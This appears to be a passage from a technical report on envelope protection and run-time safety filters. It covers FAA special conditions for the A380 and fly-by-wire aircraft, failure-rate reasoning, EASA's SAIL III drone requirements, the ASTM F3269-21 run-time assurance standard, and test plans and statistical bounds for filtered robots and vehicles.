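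In June 2026, the FAA proposed amendments to part 25 that would reduce the number of special conditions. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists emergency exits, lavatory fire protection, thrust levers and operation without normal electrical power among the subjects, but not envelope protection. The last of the listed items concerns fly-by-wire aircraft, which cannot fly without electrical power, and the A380 also needed a special condition for this.

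The proposal is not yet law. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on 15 September, lists an August extension of the comment period but no final rule on envelope protection. The agency still writes conditions for individual designs. *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66* (Ryan, 2026) describes a helicopter whose new control system removes the mechanical feedback pilots are used to. The FAA wants those pilots to remain aware of the control limits, as it did for the A380.

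A general rule would make it harder to justify testing in ice at 2 knots a second for one jet and 3 for another. It would also have to suit both a sidestick with hard limits and a control column that becomes harder to move. A rule that states the required result and leaves the manoeuvres to official guidance could probably cover both designs.

### How often the protection may fail

Regulators express reliability as a failure rate per flight hour. Multiplying the rate by a million gives the expected number of failures in a million hours.

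| Rate per flight hour | Expected failures per million flight hours | Average interval for one aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 25 years |
| 10⁻⁹, the usual figure for "extremely improbable" | 0.001 | 250,000 years |

Boeing asked the FAA to limit the failure probability of the A380's overspeed protection to 10⁻⁵, as the FAA had for the 777. The FAA kept that as the normal requirement but allows up to 10⁻³ if the crew get an alert and instructions to slow down, and if no aircraft departs with the system broken.

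A hundredfold increase in failures sounds like a large concession, but the time an aircraft spends unprotected matters as well. Elsewhere in the A380 conditions, for failures that affect the structure, the FAA uses the quantity

Q = T × P

where P is the failure rate per hour and T the average time in hours that the aircraft spends in the failed state. Suppose a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and mechanics find it 500 hours later on average. Then Q is 0.005, so the aircraft is unprotected for 0.5% of its flying time. A failure at 10⁻³ that the crew know about, and that mechanics repair after five flight hours, gives the same result. If the crew also slow down within five minutes, which restores the speed margin, the exposed time falls to about 0.008%.

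This supports the FAA's reasoning as long as the alert works and the crew respond to it. It does not help if the protection fails during the dive it was meant to limit. Crews would also have to respond correctly up to 1,000 times in a million hours instead of 10, and each time they could miss the alert or slow down too late.

The FAA has since set different requirements for another aircraft's high-speed protection. In a May 2013 notice, it required both a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ and an alert, but it allowed the aircraft to depart with the system broken if its maximum speed was reduced.

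The aircraft must also be flyable after the failure. Test pilots rate the A380's handling as satisfactory, adequate or controllable. After a probable failure in the normal envelope, the handling must be satisfactory in light turbulence and at least adequate in moderate turbulence. After an improbable failure, it must still be adequate in light turbulence. A sensor fault must never produce a limit so tight that the pilot cannot manoeuvre safely.

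### Medium-risk drones in Europe

EASA, the European regulator, grades drone operations on a six-level scale called the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL). EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2025) defines medium risk as levels III and IV. At level III, designers declare that they meet the requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* (2025), level IV requires a design verification report.

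A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement. EASA's *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#18 "Envelope Protection"* (2023) is the consultation draft of the one for envelope protection, and a later EASA reference table lists that means of compliance as adopted. According to the table, designers can also use it as a starting point for the matching requirement, point 2528, in EASA's special condition for light drones.

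Under the draft, the protection must stop the remote pilot from taking the drone out of its envelope with "any single input under normal operating conditions". It must also prevent a single input from leaving the drone unable to recover in time. A single input means the use of one control for too short a time for the pilot to notice and correct the mistake. If a pilot needs two seconds to do that, the protection must handle a full stick deflection lasting two seconds.

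The designer has to support five claims:

- The designer has established the envelope for normal operation.
- The analysis covers the relevant quantities, such as speed, attitude, rotation rates and power.
- The protection runs in the flight control system on board the drone.
- Flight tests, analysis or simulation show that it works, including for critical combinations of those quantities.
- The pilot gets the necessary feedback and can regain control.

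A drone whose shape resists stalling, or that lacks the control power to overload itself, needs no extra software to enforce that limit. The draft also suggests designing switches so that a pilot has to take two separate actions before, for instance, releasing a heavy payload or switching off stabilisation.

This is much less demanding than airliner certification. At level III, a designer can develop the software in-house or buy it, without following a specific standard. The designer has to keep the evidence but may never have to send it to EASA. The criterion covers one mistaken input at a time. A designer should also test full forward and full descent together, because a startled pilot may well move both sticks.

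### The standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, is the current standard for run-time assurance, the approach behind the Simplex design. It replaced a 2017 edition that covered only drones. The new edition is still meant mainly for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

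The standard divides the protection into an input manager for incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Engineers must develop these parts to the level of assurance set by a separate safety assessment. The controller being monitored, called the complex function, can then be something engineers could not certify in the usual way, such as a neural network or a car component whose source code is unavailable. A person can also serve as the recovery function or as the complex function. In the latter case, the arrangement is envelope protection in the sense used for airliners.

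Under ASTM's process, engineers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the specification of the whole system, and then verify that the system meets them. The standard does not provide a pass mark or a failure rate, and it leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes.

One of its appendices works through timing, which a test of separate components can easily miss. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 metres a second. Its position data is 0.05 seconds old, the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the switch and recovery function take another 0.15 seconds. In the worst case, the drone travels 4.5 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs a further 37.5 metres to stop. That makes 42 metres in total, so a monitor that acts 40 metres from the edge would let the drone cross even if it detected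 every approach correctly.

The standard also allows engineers to update the complex function after certification with little new approval work. But a new version may lead the machine into hazards that the monitor does not check for, such as the X-62A's loss of speed in the Guardrails flights. Engineers should therefore repeat some tests of the whole machine after each update.

### A test plan for a filtered robot or vehicle

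The same questions apply to a robot or vehicle with a safety filter. A test plan for the vehicle approaching a wall could vary the following.

| What to vary | Suggested values | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2.5 to 4 m/s² | Errors in the model |
| Delay | 0 to 0.4 seconds | Late sensors, computers and brakes |
| Distance reading | Correct, offset, frozen, spiking or missing | Checks on false data |
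| Request | Normal driving, full acceleration or rapid reversals | Ordinary use and the worst command |
| Starting state | Well inside the safe set, at its edge or outside it | Smooth engagement and recovery |

Testers need to vary these together as well as one at a time. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second when the filter applies full braking 17 metres from the wall. By the stopping distances worked out earlier, the vehicle still stops in time with weak brakes alone (16.7 metres) or a 0.3-second delay alone (15.5 metres). With both faults, it needs 19.7 metres and hits the wall at 4 metres a second.

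A simulator can run all 1,125 combinations of five values each for braking, delay and distance reading, and three each for the other two variables. Testers can then repeat the worst combinations and a random sample on the real machine, with a soft barrier in place of the wall. The random sample checks that the simulator predicts ordinary runs correctly.

Four measurements matter most:

- **Violations:** how often the machine crossed a physical limit, and by how much. A 1-centimetre excursion and a collision at 4 metres a second should not count as the same result.
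- **False interventions:** the number per hour of normal driving.
- **Lost performance:** the extra time or distance the filter caused, compared with runs that were safe without it.
- **Operator response:** how soon the operator noticed an intervention or a failure, and whether they eased off, pushed harder or switched the filter off.

An independent instrument has to measure the first two. If the filter and the test log both rely on the same distance sensor and it freezes, the log will still show a safe distance when the vehicle hits the wall. Testers should also run the same requests without the filter. If the vehicle doesn't hit anything in those runs either, the absence of collisions with the filter on is very little evidence that the filter works.

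To measure the operator's response fairly, testers should include people who have not practised with the system and should not tell them when a fault will occur. In some runs, testers should also switch the filter off without warning, in a place where a collision would do no harm, to see whether operators have come to rely on it.

### What 1,000 trials without a violation show

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 trials without a violation. If each trial has the same probability p of a violation, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

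(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest value of p that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 trials produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3%, or three violations in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 trials would produce no violations less than 5% of the time. For a large number n of trials without a violation, the bound is close to 3/n.

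The true rate could be well below the bound, or even zero. A robot with a rate of 0.1% would get through 1,000 trials without a violation 37% of the time. A rate of 0.3% may be too high for some uses. If 100 robots each make ten trips a day, that rate means an average of three violations a day.

The calculation also applies only to the conditions in the trials. Suppose 1% of real trips cross a wet floor, and the filter fails on all of them. If every trial took place on a dry floor, the filter could pass them all and still fail on 1% of real trips, more than three times the bound. For the same reason, testers cannot use deliberately extreme trials to estimate how often the machine will fail in ordinary service.

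Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 repeats in each of 20 rooms, and the result depends mainly on the room, testers have effectively sampled only 20 cases. The bound on the share of rooms where the robot fails is then about 14%. Trials also stop being a fair test once engineers have used them to tune the filter, so the final count should come from new trials run without changing the software.

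Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as regulators require for airliners. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running. The flaw behind the Qantas accident caused one pitch-down in 28 million flight hours, so even 300,000 hours of flying would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Manufacturers therefore also analyze how each component can fail and how failures can combine.
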